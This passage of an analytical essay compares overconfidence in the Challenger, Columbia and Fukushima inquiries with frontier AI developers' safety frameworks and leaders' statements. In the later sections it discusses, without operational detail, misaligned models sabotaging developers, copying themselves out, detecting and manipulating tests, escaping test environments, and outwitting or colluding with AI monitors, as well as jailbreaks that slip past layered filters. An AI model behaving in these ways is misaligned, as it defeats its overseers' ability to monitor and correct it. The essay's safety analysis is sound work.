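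The two men later agreed that both explanations are true, and that deliberate distortion matters more as the stakes and the pressure from above increase. Frontier AI companies raise billions of dollars and compete for the same customers, so both the stakes and the pressure are high for them. This is another reason to trust their public statements less than private estimates like the ones Kahneman's team wrote down.

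### Carrying on when the evidence says stop

After Fox gave his figures, Kahneman's team talked for a few minutes and then went on as before. "We should have quit that day," Kahneman wrote. Researchers call this escalation of commitment, which Flyvbjerg defines as using past investment to justify further investment, despite new evidence that the decision may be wrong.

In Barry Staw's classic 1976 experiment, business students played an executive who had to give research money to one of two divisions of a company. Some made the first choice themselves, and others learned that a previous executive had made it. Staw then told them that the chosen division had done well or badly, and asked them to divide another $20 million between the two. Students who had made the first choice and seen it fail gave that division about $13 million on average, more than any other group did. In a 2012 meta-analysis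 of decades of later research, Dustin Sleesman and colleagues found that personal responsibility and money already spent both tend to make people persist.

Persisting isn't always a mistake. Suppose a company has spent $900 million of a planned $1 billion on training a model when it learns that the model will earn only $300 million. Finishing costs another $100 million and brings in $300 million, so the company should finish, even though it shouldn't have started. For the same reason, a promise to pause becomes harder to keep as a training run nears its end, because stopping then saves little money and gives up the whole model. Leaders may not foresee this when they make the promise.

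Staw did not ask the students beforehand whether they would abandon a failing division, so his experiment shows that people keep going, but not that they wrongly expect to stop. A direct test would compare what people say they will do at a trigger with what they do when they reach it. In the laboratory work, people who felt more control over a light bulb carried on for longer as the rewards declined. A developer's confidence that it can fix problems along the way could likewise make it less willing to pause.

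### How far these findings apply to AI developers

AI developers resemble the people in these studies in several ways. Like railway promoters, they need outsiders to fund large projects before anyone knows the results. Their leaders often have a record of bold bets that succeeded. Developers also work to deadlines, as Olympic organisers do. *The Oxford Olympics Study 2024* (2024) suggests that the Games go so far over budget partly because organisers can change neither the opening date nor the events, so any problem adds to the cost. If a developer fixes a model's release date and abilities, the time for safety testing may shrink instead.

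Some differences favour the developers. They train one model after another, so they get more practice at forecasting costs and schedules than a city that hosts a single Olympics. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found the smallest overruns in projects that repeat a standard unit many times, such as solar farms, and a data centre full of identical chips is similar in some ways. But delivering models on time doesn't make a company good at judging whether it can contain them.

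Feedback about safety is much poorer. Anyone can see that a railway has opened late, but a company may never learn how close it came to an accident that didn't happen. There is also no record of past catastrophes from advanced AI to compare a forecast with. Planners of fusion power plants have a milder version of this problem, because no record of commercial fusion plants exists. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) reports that these planners have begun to borrow overrun figures from other large projects. It questions whether the figures transfer to a new technology, but finds no other practical way to base a correction on evidence. Overrun figures give AI developers a reason to distrust a confident plan, but developers can't use them to work out the probability that a safeguard will fail.

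## What accident inquiries found about confidence in control

The best records of what people believed about safety come from accident inquiries. Three of the best documented cases are the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia and the meltdowns at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant.

### Challenger

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked past an O-ring, a rubber seal in a joint in one of its two solid-fuel boosters. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the official inquiry's report, compared NASA estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, and managers at 1 in 100,000. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to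 lose only one.

The record of earlier rockets supported the engineers' view. A NASA range safety officer counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, and that great care might bring it below 1 in 100 but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials rejected the comparison because those rockets had carried no crew. They wrote that with a crew on board, the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or should be.

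Even engineers who knew the hardware well sometimes gave optimistic estimates. Engineers at the manufacturer of the shuttle's main engines put the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000, about one-thirtieth of the 1 in 300 estimated by engineers at NASA's Marshall center. An independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable.

Gas had damaged O-rings on earlier flights, although the design allowed for none. On one flight it had eroded a ring by a third of its radius. In a test, a ring had failed only when cut one full radius deep, so officials claimed a "safety factor of three". Feynman replied that a safety factor is a margin for unexpected loads. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under ordinary traffic, the design has failed, even though the bridge is still standing.

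The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* describes it as people gradually redefining an anomaly as normal. According to Columbia Magazine, NASA came to see the O-ring problem as an acceptable risk because engineers kept applying fixes and the shuttle kept returning safely. Vaughan's 1996 book on the launch decision looks beyond the familiar explanation that managers gave in to a schedule. According to PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), she also blamed groups' failure to share what they knew and a habit of explaining away unwelcome results. On this account, people who would have refused to fly with a badly eroded seal in 1981 could come to accept one through several smaller steps, without anyone making a single reckless choice.

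The shuttle's 24 earlier flights could not justify the managers' figure. Even if the engineers were right and the risk was 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of 24 successes in a row was 0.99^24, or about 79%, so NASA would probably have seen the same perfect record.

It is harder to say whether the managers believed their own figure. Feynman suggested that they either wanted to reassure the government and keep its funding or sincerely believed it. Richard Truly, a senior NASA official, later said he didn't think calling the shuttle "operational" had fooled anybody in the programme, which supports the first explanation. But officials also used the "safety factor of three" when arguing among themselves about whether to fly. This is better evidence of sincere overconfidence than the managers' figure, which may also have served to protect NASA's budget.

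Of the four links in a conditional plan, noticing worked best. Engineers saw the erosion and warned about the cold weather before the Challenger launch. But the threshold had shifted from no erosion to a tolerable amount, and the decision went wrong too. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), the official inquiry, the Rogers Commission, found that NASA had asked a contractor "to prove that it was not safe to launch", which the engineers did not have enough data to do. Managers overestimated their control over the booster joint, but NASA did have full power to delay the launch.

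### Columbia

Seventeen years later, a piece of foam insulation broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the wing. The damage destroyed the shuttle on its return in February 2003 and killed another seven astronauts. Foam had been hitting shuttles for 22 years, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how NASA had come to treat these strikes as a maintenance problem. Launch videos showed that this strike was unlike any before it, but managers refused to order images of the shuttle in orbit because they saw no need for them. The board called the attitudes of managers and engineers "clearly overconfident". Vaughan recalls that even a few days after the accident, the programme manager held up a piece of foam, saying "We were comfortable with it", and dismissed it as a probable cause.

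The decision failed because nobody found out how bad the damage was, even though cameras had recorded the foam strike. The managers were also "convinced, without study, that nothing could be done" if the shuttle turned out to be badly damaged. They overestimated how well the shuttle could withstand foam and may have underestimated what they could do in response. They had no reason to plan a rescue because they saw no danger, and little reason to look for damage because they thought a rescue was impossible.

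The Rogers Commission recommended a safety office with direct authority across the agency, independent of the programmes it checked. NASA created the office but withheld the direct authority, and safety staff still got much of their funding from those programmes. In September 2001 a senior NASA official testified that the agency had cut the shuttle's risk by more than a factor of five. Even if that was true, a fivefold cut from 1 in 100 would still have left a risk of 1 in 500.

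The Columbia board concluded that the shuttle could not fly safely for more than a few years "based solely on renewed post-accident vigilance", as Graham Warwick reported for FlightGlobal. The board therefore recommended an independent technical authority. Engineers outside the shuttle programme would be responsible for the technical requirements and decide on any waivers, so managers under pressure to meet a launch date could no longer relax them.

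NASA gave this authority to individual engineers, called warrant holders, and paid them from a central fund instead of programme budgets. SpaceRef reported that the task group overseeing the shuttle's return to flight judged that NASA had met the intent of the board's management recommendations. After about a year, a new administrator moved the authority into NASA's existing engineering departments. Programme managers still could not change the technical requirements for safe operation, but the engineers who set those requirements now belonged to the ordinary chain of command at each centre.

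The shuttle flew 22 more missions before it retired in 2011, and every crew returned safely. This doesn't show that the reform worked, because even with a 1 in 100 risk of losing the crew on each flight, 22 safe missions in a row would happen about 80% of the time.

### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake of magnitude 9.0 struck off north-eastern Japan. The reactors at Fukushima Daiichi shut down automatically, but a tsunami then flooded the emergency generators, and the reactors overheated. Japan's parliament set up an independent commission, NAIIC, which reported in 2012 that the accident was man-made and that people could have foreseen and prevented it. The commission found that the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO, had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power to the plant.

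The regulators had nonetheless decided that plants need not prepare for a long power failure, because they thought one was unlikely, and had asked the operators to write the justification. The belief that a severe accident could not happen in Japan became known as the "safety myth". The commission found that TEPCO opposed new safety rules partly because they would have disrupted its plants and weakened its position in lawsuits, so it is hard to tell how much of the myth its leaders believed.

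Japanese judges have disagreed about what the executives should have foreseen. Much of the dispute was about a government earthquake forecast that implied a far larger tsunami than the plant could withstand. Prosecutors said three executives knew a wave above 10 metres could cause a disaster, according to DW's *Japan clears executives in Fukushima disaster case* (2019). The Tokyo District Court acquitted them in 2019, partly because it doubted that the forecast was "objectively reliable". In a shareholder suit in 2022, the same court found the forecast "scientifically credible" and the tsunami foreseeable, according to JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025). It ordered four former executives to pay TEPCO more than 13 trillion yen.

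The executives have since won both cases. In March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of the two surviving defendants and called a tsunami of that size unforeseeable, Newsday reported. Three months later the Tokyo High Court overturned the 13 trillion yen award. It held that TEPCO should have respected the forecast, but that the forecast was not a strong enough basis for urgent building work, according to Nuclear Engineering International. These rulings settle whether the executives were legally at fault, but not whether they judged the risk well.

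If the Diet commission was right, the third link failed, because people at TEPCO saw the danger and put off acting. CNIC's *Former TEPCO Management Not Responsible for Fukushima Nuclear Disaster*, an account by a group critical of nuclear power, adds that employees had asked for protective measures, which the executives delayed and rejected even after TEPCO's executive committee had approved them. The executives may have trusted the existing defences too much, sincerely doubted the forecast, or not wanted to spend the money, so the delay doesn't prove that they were overconfident.

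The fourth link is also disputed. In September 2026 an Osaka court ruled that the accident would have been hard to avoid even if the government had regulated TEPCO properly (张, 2026, *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者*). That may be true of a sea wall built for a smaller wave, but it is less convincing for watertight doors or generators on higher ground, which could have helped whatever the height of the wall.

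### Hindsight and the missing successes

Hindsight bias is the tendency, after learning an outcome, to think it was more predictable than it was. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of an obscure nineteenth-century war. Those who were told how it ended rated that ending as more likely than the others did. Accident investigators always know the outcome when they search years of paperwork for the memo that mattered. The managers received that memo among hundreds of unimportant ones.

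Inquiries also study only failures. Suppose managers on 100 hazardous projects each ignore an engineer's warning, and one project ends in disaster. The inquiry will find the ignored warning, but investigators would have found one in the other 99 projects too. Without studying those projects, nobody can tell how much ignoring an engineer's warning raises the risk of disaster.

Some of the shuttle evidence avoids the first problem because it dates from before the accident. In 1999, four years before the loss of Columbia, a review team warned that the programme was using past success to justify accepting more risk. In 2002 another group found that NASA had no truly independent safety body with the power to stop a mission. But outside reviewers weren't always so alert. In 1996 NASA's own advisory panel found that handing much of the shuttle's operation to a contractor had created no unacceptable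 risks.

The managers' probability estimate can also be tested against later flights. NASA flew 88 shuttle missions from its return to service in 1988 through Columbia's last flight. The chance of losing at least one shuttle over those missions would have been about 0.09% at the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 per flight, and about 59% at the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100. One loss in 88 flights is too little evidence to establish the true rate, but it makes the managers' figure very hard to defend. The engineers' figure also calls for some caution, because Feynman collected their estimates after Challenger, when hindsight could have made them more pessimistic.

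Feynman partly avoided the second problem by examining two systems that had not failed. The main engines worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight, yet he found that NASA had loosened its standards for them too, so this loosening was more common than accidents were. NASA originally required test engines to run without failure for twice as long as the engine it was certifying. When turbine blades began to crack, it set the limit at 1,375 seconds, the earliest point at which inspectors had found cracks. It then argued that a crack was not a failure unless the blade broke, and by that definition no engine had ever failed.

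By contrast, Feynman saw no sign of slipping standards in the shuttle's flight software, although managers had recently suggested cutting its tests to save money. A separate group tested the software as a suspicious customer would, and everyone treated an error found at that stage as serious. The comparison is fairer than one between NASA and an unrelated organisation because it looks at the same agency in the same years. It still covers only one team, and software errors may be easier to test for than worn seals.

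### Can organisations run dangerous systems safely?

Two schools of thought disagree about how much control such organisations can have. In setting out normal-accident theory in 1984, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are unavoidable in some systems because their parts interact in ways nobody foresees and trouble spreads too fast for people to step in. High-reliability theory grew out of studies of organisations that do dangerous work with few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. Its supporters argue that good design, training and management can make up for human error.

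The Columbia board used both theories and compared NASA with organisations that had good safety records. The US Navy's reactor programme had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Its director serves for at least eight years, and when nobody dissents, managers must challenge the decision themselves. The board also reported that military launches checked by the independent Aerospace Corporation failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. But the board chose these organisations because they had done well, which creates the same kind of selection problem as studying only failures, and the two sets of launches may have differed in ways other than the checks.

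A long record is still much better evidence than a short one, so the Navy had more reason for confidence than NASA did. If the risk is constant and no accident occurs in n trials, one can be 95% confident that the risk per trial is below roughly 3/n. That limit is about 1 in 1,800 per reactor-year for the Navy and about 1 in 8 per flight for the shuttle before Challenger.

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested high-reliability theory against the history of the American nuclear arsenal. The theory should have fitted this case well, because the arsenal had strict discipline, generous funding, many backup systems and no accidental nuclear detonation. But Sagan found a long series of near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, for example, a guard at a base in Minnesota mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder and raised the alarm. A wiring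 fault at an airfield in Wisconsin turned this into the signal to launch, and pilots headed for the runway in aircraft carrying nuclear weapons. Sagan concluded that normal-accident theory fitted this history better, and that the military had often covered up its mistakes or explained them away instead of learning from them.

Defenders of high-reliability theory can reply that somebody stopped those aircraft in time, as somebody did in every other case. The disagreement is partly about whether a near miss shows that the defences work or that luck has prevented an accident so far and may not last. Sagan's evidence shows that an organisation can come close to an accident many times and still have a clean record, though it doesn't prove that an accident was inevitable.

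He also found that extra safeguards can add danger, as the alarm did in Wisconsin. Even harmless backups may help less than they seem to. If two alarms each miss 10% of emergencies, and their failures are independent, both will miss only 1%. But if they also share a power supply that fails in 5% of emergencies, both will miss about 6%. At Fukushima, one flood disabled the reactors' backup generators.

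### Patterns that survive the objections

The best-supported finding is that people mistake an absence of failures for evidence that they are in control. Reviewers noticed this at NASA before the Columbia accident, and Feynman found the same reasoning applied to engines that had not failed. In laboratory studies, people also overestimate their control when the outcome they want keeps happening regardless of what they do. The evidence that this mistake causes accidents is weaker, because nobody has counted how many organisations relax their standards without having an accident. The Challenger and Columbia findings are also not fully independent, since Vaughan wrote most of the chapter of the Columbia board's report that compares the two accidents.

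A second pattern is that people saw a danger but could not stop it. The O-ring engineers, the Columbia team that wanted images and, according to CNIC, TEPCO's employees all failed to change the decisions. Their warnings may seem clearer in hindsight than they were at the time, but NASA still told a contractor to prove the Challenger launch unsafe, and its safety office still lacked direct authority years later. An organisation that requires objectors to prove a danger will usually go ahead when the evidence is unclear, even if its managers are honest.

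Knowing about overconfidence also seems to give little lasting protection. NASA had a very public lesson in it when Challenger was lost in 1986, but by the time Columbia was lost in 2003, the old habits had returned. AI developers can expect the same difficulty with their own near misses. When a model gets out of a test environment without doing serious harm, the company can treat the incident as a warning or as proof that its defences held, and it has a reason to prefer the second interpretation because treating the incident as a warning would delay its schedule.

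## What developers' documents and leaders say about control

NASA's managers stated their confidence as a number, so Feynman could show it was far too high. AI developers' safety frameworks set out what a company will do when a model becomes dangerous, but not how likely the plan is to fail, so critics have less to check.

### Five frameworks side by side

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as the current version on 2 December. It has four capability thresholds. A model crosses one if it could:

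- help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons
- stand in for the few experts able to design new ones
- sabotage the organisations that rely on it
- automate research or dramatically speed it up

Anthropic wrote these thresholds and judges for itself whether a model has crossed them. Its experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to develop or release. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, normally hear of the decision afterwards. The decision needs their approval only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other developers' models would pose anyway.

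Anthropic's policy contains numbers for a model's abilities but none for acceptable risk. For example, a model crosses the research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. To show that a model is safe, a developer should make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely, but the policy doesn't define "strong" or "significantly". Anthropic concedes that companies may have very different ideas of good risk assessment, and thinks third parties should ideally judge the arguments.

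A company that sets its own thresholds can also change them. One way for a model to cross Anthropic's research threshold is to double the pace of AI progress. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), in force that April, the pace had to be double what the company would expect without much help from AI. By July it also had to be double the fastest sustained pace Anthropic had observed without such help. Anthropic may have had a good reason for the change, because a measured pace is more reliable than a guess about what would have happened without that help. But the change made the threshold harder to cross as the models were getting close to it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed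 the early warning threshold.

At least one revision was stricter on the company. The April threshold for new biological weapons covered damage far beyond that of COVID-19, and the July threshold also covers damage comparable to that of COVID-19.

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (Collman, Rogero and Brewer, April 2025) compares Anthropic's framework at the time with those of four other developers. The paper is part of a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit known for its pessimism about advanced AI. The table shows those four frameworks beside Anthropic's current one.

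| Framework | Standard for going ahead | Dangers not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | The chief executive and scaling officer find the risk assessment adequate | Staff must explain how they chose which threats to assess |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | A risk rating, after safeguards, of "medium" or below for release and "high" or below for further development | Staff keep looking for new categories of risk as they emerge |
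| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | A company body finds the safety case adequate before general release | The thresholds cover the main foreseeable paths to severe harm |
| Meta, February 2025 | Development stops if a model reaches the critical threshold and Meta can't reduce the risk | A danger counts only if staff can trace how it would happen and simulate it |
| xAI, draft of February 2025 | Benchmark scores stay within stated limits | xAI had not finished its plans for loss of control |

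OpenAI replaced its version in April 2025, and Google DeepMind revised its own that September. The table therefore compares a recent Anthropic text with older ones from its rivals, which may unfairly favor Anthropic.

All five companies set their own thresholds, and none stated acceptable risk as a probability. OpenAI came closest by saying it would continue developing a model rated "high", a rating that included models that could enable anyone with basic training in a relevant field to create a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat. xAI set numerical limits on test scores, but a model that rarely lies on a test of honesty may still lie elsewhere.

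### The MIRI critique, premise by premise

Collman and colleagues argue, roughly, that the harm from frontier AI has no known upper limit. They expect any list of foreseen dangers to leave some out, tests to miss some abilities, and safeguards to fail sometimes. In their view, the frameworks include no estimates of these errors, so a company that goes ahead is acting as if the remaining risk were small without having shown that it is.

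Few developers would dispute that the harm from AI, unlike the harm from a collapsed bridge, could be unlimited. Anthropic's definition of catastrophic risk includes threats to human existence. The scale of the possible harm affects how much error society can tolerate, but it doesn't show that developers are making errors.

The premise about incomplete lists is stronger. According to Collman and colleagues, oil companies distinguish risks they have formally documented from risks they did not expect, and they investigate near misses to turn the second kind into the first. The critique's best example from AI is persuasion. Anthropic left highly persuasive models out of its March 2025 framework because it did not yet understand the danger well enough. In the same document, it promised to make a compelling case that no threat it had left out posed a substantial risk.

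Anthropic's July 2026 policy still sets no threshold for persuasion, but the company now has to defend its list of threats in public. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published that August, argues, among other claims, that "Threat modeling is sufficient." The report covers eight ways a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could cause a catastrophe, from undermining safety research to copying itself out of the company's systems. Outsiders can now propose additions. The argument that the list omits nothing important rests largely on staff having looked hard for other threats, which is weak evidence about dangers nobody has imagined.

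Collman and colleagues rightly make the familiar point that a model may be able to do more than a low test score shows. Their objection to the companies' wording is weaker. They insert qualifiers they consider missing, so that models that "pose" a risk become models that "we assess to" pose one. But a rule for models that pose a risk doesn't imply that the company will identify every such model, just as a hospital rule to isolate patients with measles doesn't imply that doctors never miss a case. It matters more whether the company has a plan for the models its tests miss.

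Anthropic's later documents go some way towards such a plan. The July 2026 policy warns that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests, and it requires external reviewers to know how tests can mislead. The Risk Report lists among its limitations that models may be better at hiding what they do than the company believes.

The premise about safeguards drew partly on users' success in breaking them, often within days of a release. It also covered models that work against their developers. In early 2025 Anthropic still described a model that tries to subvert its operators as a future risk, although it had already published an experiment in which one of its models did so. The newer policy addresses this directly. It has a separate threshold for sabotage by misaligned models, and the first part of the Risk Report's analysis covers that risk.

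The demand for numbers remains largely unmet. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that its new Risk Reports would "quantify risk" across its released models, but it states its main conclusions in words. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". In August 2026 the company raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to the security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing the worse rating, but readers can't tell whether the risk rose from, say, 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 or from 1 in 100 to 1 in 20.

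Inferring that a company is overconfident because its plan is incomplete is the last and hardest step to establish, since a company could publish such a plan while its leaders privately expected it to fail half the time. Collman and colleagues show that plans from early 2025 left out important ways the plans could fail. They write that they can only guess at the mixture of honest mistakes, habit, motivated reasoning and cynicism behind the gaps.

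### Three replies

A developer can answer that a policy is there to instruct staff, not to forecast, so leaving out the chance of failure proves nothing about what anyone believes. This is a good defence against the charge of overconfidence, but not of poor risk management. Collman and colleagues accept that the framework need not contain the probabilities, but they ask for a process that produces them, and they found none in any of the five.

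Another reply is that developers already allow for error by acting early. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, for instance, had alert thresholds designed to flag a model before it reached a dangerous level. Anthropic went further in February 2026. It concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its research threshold, but admitted that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence and took more subjective judgement than it liked. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, much as it would have had to if the model had crossed the threshold. A company that fully trusted its tests would have had little reason to do this. Still, a safety margin protects only against dangers that somebody has listed, and the company chooses how wide to make it.

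The third reply is that invented probabilities may mislead. Collman and colleagues cite NASA as an organisation that publishes its estimates of catastrophic failure, but the shuttle managers' figure also came from NASA. Such a number can do more harm than no number if it reassures people. Anthropic's first policy contained a small example of false precision, a safety buffer based on a sixfold increase in scale. In October 2024 the company acknowledged that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one area to establish that buffer, and that its methods could not predict buffers with confidence.

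This reply works best against single, precise figures. Using words instead doesn't solve the problem, because nobody can check "low" against later events. Even a rough guess can affect a decision, since a company might reasonably continue at a 0.2% risk of disaster and stop at 20%. Asking several people who know the system for separate ranges, with reasons, would avoid most of the false precision and show how much they disagree.

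### What the probabilities do to a plan

A conditional plan works only if all four of its links hold, so it can fail often even when each link is likely to hold. If each link holds 90% of the time, as in the flood example, the plan works about 66% of the time. If each holds 95% of the time, the plan still works only about 81% of the time (0.95⁴). For the whole plan to be 95% reliable, each link would need to hold almost 99% of the time.

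In its argument about sabotage, Anthropic's Risk Report rates several kinds of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "likely to be mitigated". For threats that the company could still reverse, the reasoning has four steps. A model that intended harm would probably try many times, many of those attempts would happen where monitors could see them, the monitors would catch at least one, and the company would then fix the problem. If each step were 90% likely given the ones before it, the company would have about a 66% chance of stopping the harm. Most people would call both 66% and 95% "likely", so a reader can't tell from the word how much risk remains.

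Layered safeguards work differently, because a single layer can be enough to prevent harm. The chance that two layers both fail is:

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has failed)

Two safety layers that each fail 10% of the time fail together only 1% of the time if their failures are independent. If half of the first layer's failures also defeat the second, they fail together 5% of the time. If whatever defeats one always defeats the other, they fail together 10% of the time, and the second layer adds nothing.

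In 2024 Anthropic described a plan for four layers of safeguards: access controls, live filters on requests and answers, later monitoring, and a rapid response to newly found jailbreaks. With a hypothetical 10% failure rate for each layer, a dangerous request would get past all four once in 10,000 attempts if the failures were independent, and up to once in 10 if they shared a cause. Adding more layers would widen the gap between these two rates.

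The filters and monitors could all fail for the same reason, because they are AI models that the same company may train on the same known attacks. A disguised request that fools one could fool the rest. Google DeepMind's 2025 plan to have software monitor a model's written reasoning has a similar problem. Collman and colleagues point out that the monitor would be either a weaker AI, which a cleverer model might outwit, or a copy of the same model, which might collude with it.

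Attackers make the figure that assumes independence even less realistic, because they don't choose requests at random. Someone who finds the one phrasing in 10,000 that works can use it every time. Collman and colleagues say that a defence that covers 99% of the ways in may succeed only 1% of the time. A layer can also be missing without anyone knowing. The post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that Anthropic had disclosed a gap in one of its filters that had gone unnoticed for eleven months.

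Layering safeguards is still worthwhile, because two partly independent safeguards are better than one. Leaders become overconfident when they multiply the layers' failure rates without checking whether the layers share weaknesses.

### What the leaders have said

Documents pass through lawyers and committees, so leaders' own statements may be a better guide to what they believe. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team to solve, within four years, the core technical problems of controlling superintelligent AI, and promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. OpenAI said it was optimistic but acknowledged that success was not guaranteed. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike said publicly that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety and that his team had struggled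 to get enough computing power.

The four years end in July 2027. In September 2026, with ten months left, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. His assessment is far from the optimism of 2023.

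The team did not last long enough to test whether OpenAI had overestimated its control over AI. If OpenAI's leaders sincerely expected in 2023 to back the project for four years, they misjudged their own future behaviour, but they may not have misjudged anything if they announced the goal mainly to attract researchers.

Anthropic's chief executive has made a broader claim. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that people's choices determine the risk of disaster from AI development, which is not fixed like the odds of a dice roll, and that the right choices can make it "very small". His "we" seems to include governments as well as companies, and he also argues for slowing down. The claim still assumes very great control, because if the danger would otherwise be large, good choices would have to remove almost all of it.

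Amodei also believes that Anthropic influences its rivals. He writes that the company's founders hoped to make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be without Anthropic. Nobody can observe a world without Anthropic to check whether they succeeded. As evidence of this influence, he says he asked new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He reports that those companies almost always became more interested in the practice afterward.

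This is some evidence of influence over practices that help with hiring, but little evidence of influence over practices that would delay a rival by months. The observer also has a stake in the answer. Amodei concedes that staying ahead also speeds up the whole field. He concludes that the company's record supports the strategy, but the record is weaker evidence because there is no comparison group.

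In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) disagrees with Amodei on behalf of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress. He argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks international coordination is probably necessary. He reads Amodei as believing that a domestic slowdown would be enough, though he admits that Amodei never says so explicitly. Amodei's earlier three-step plan did include coordination with China. They disagree mainly about how much time is needed. Lifland doubts that anyone is a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to make superintelligent AI safe, even with AI doing much of the research.

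Lifland also tries to estimate how much Anthropic achieved by delaying a large training run by six weeks while its other research continued. In his group's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which he considers a slight underestimate. The figure depends on many uncertain assumptions about how AI research works, but it illustrates how a company could greatly overestimate the control it gains from such a delay.

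### Does open doubt answer the charge?

Some people inside the companies do not seem to believe that they have the technology under control. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. A colleague, Jacob Coxon, resigned and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly.

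That counts against the simplest form of the charge, because it would be wrong to say that Pachocki or Hubinger had an illusion of control over AI systems, at least in September 2026. They were also more candid than NASA's managers were before Challenger. At OpenAI, the doubt extended to senior leadership, which includes Pachocki.

However, a company can doubt the technology and still be overconfident about other things, such as its influence on rivals or its own willingness to stop.

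Some of the doubts developers express publicly may also be insincere. Alex Bores, a New York legislator quoted by Axios, accuses technology companies of a long history of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He points to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. But such lobbying doesn't prove that a company's scientists are faking their fears, since a chief scientist and a lobbying team can want different things.

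Continuing to build despite grave doubts doesn't prove overconfidence either. Developers may see no benefit in stopping alone because they believe they have too little control over rivals, who would carry on regardless. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, applied this argument to countries when he said that America can't pause because China won't.

Doubt is more convincing when it changes what a company does. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. The trigger is a change in the leaders' own beliefs, so the commitment has no threshold, test or named judge. People would most need this promise if the leaders were overconfident, but overconfident leaders would also be the slowest to change their minds.

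## How well developers can tell that a threshold has been crossed

A trigger that depends on a test is easier to check than one that depends on leaders' beliefs, but the company still has to notice that the threshold has been crossed.

### What a failed test leaves open

A capability test gives only a lower bound on ability, because a model that fails may still be able to do the task. If a model succeeds on 5% of its attempts, a single attempt will fail 95% of the time, but 50 attempts will include at least one success about 92% of the time (1 − 0.95^50). In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques such as sampling many answers and keeping the best one, though it thought the risk of a large underestimate was low.

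A test can also be too easy. Once a model gets almost everything right, its score no longer shows how much more it can do. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, this had happened to the company's best task-based tests of AI research by the summer of 2026. Models also increasingly tell tests apart from real use, as Bengio and colleagues report, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release.

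No test can prove a model harmless, so the burden of proof matters a lot. A developer can wait for evidence that a model has crossed a threshold, much as NASA asked a contractor to prove that Challenger was unsafe to launch. Developers who act because they "cannot rule out" a crossing instead require evidence that the model is still below the threshold.

Nobody can rule out a crossing with complete certainty, so the developer must also decide how much doubt is enough. Let p be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, C the cost of the safeguards, and L the harm they would prevent if it has. The safeguards are worth applying when

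pL > C, or equivalently p > C/L

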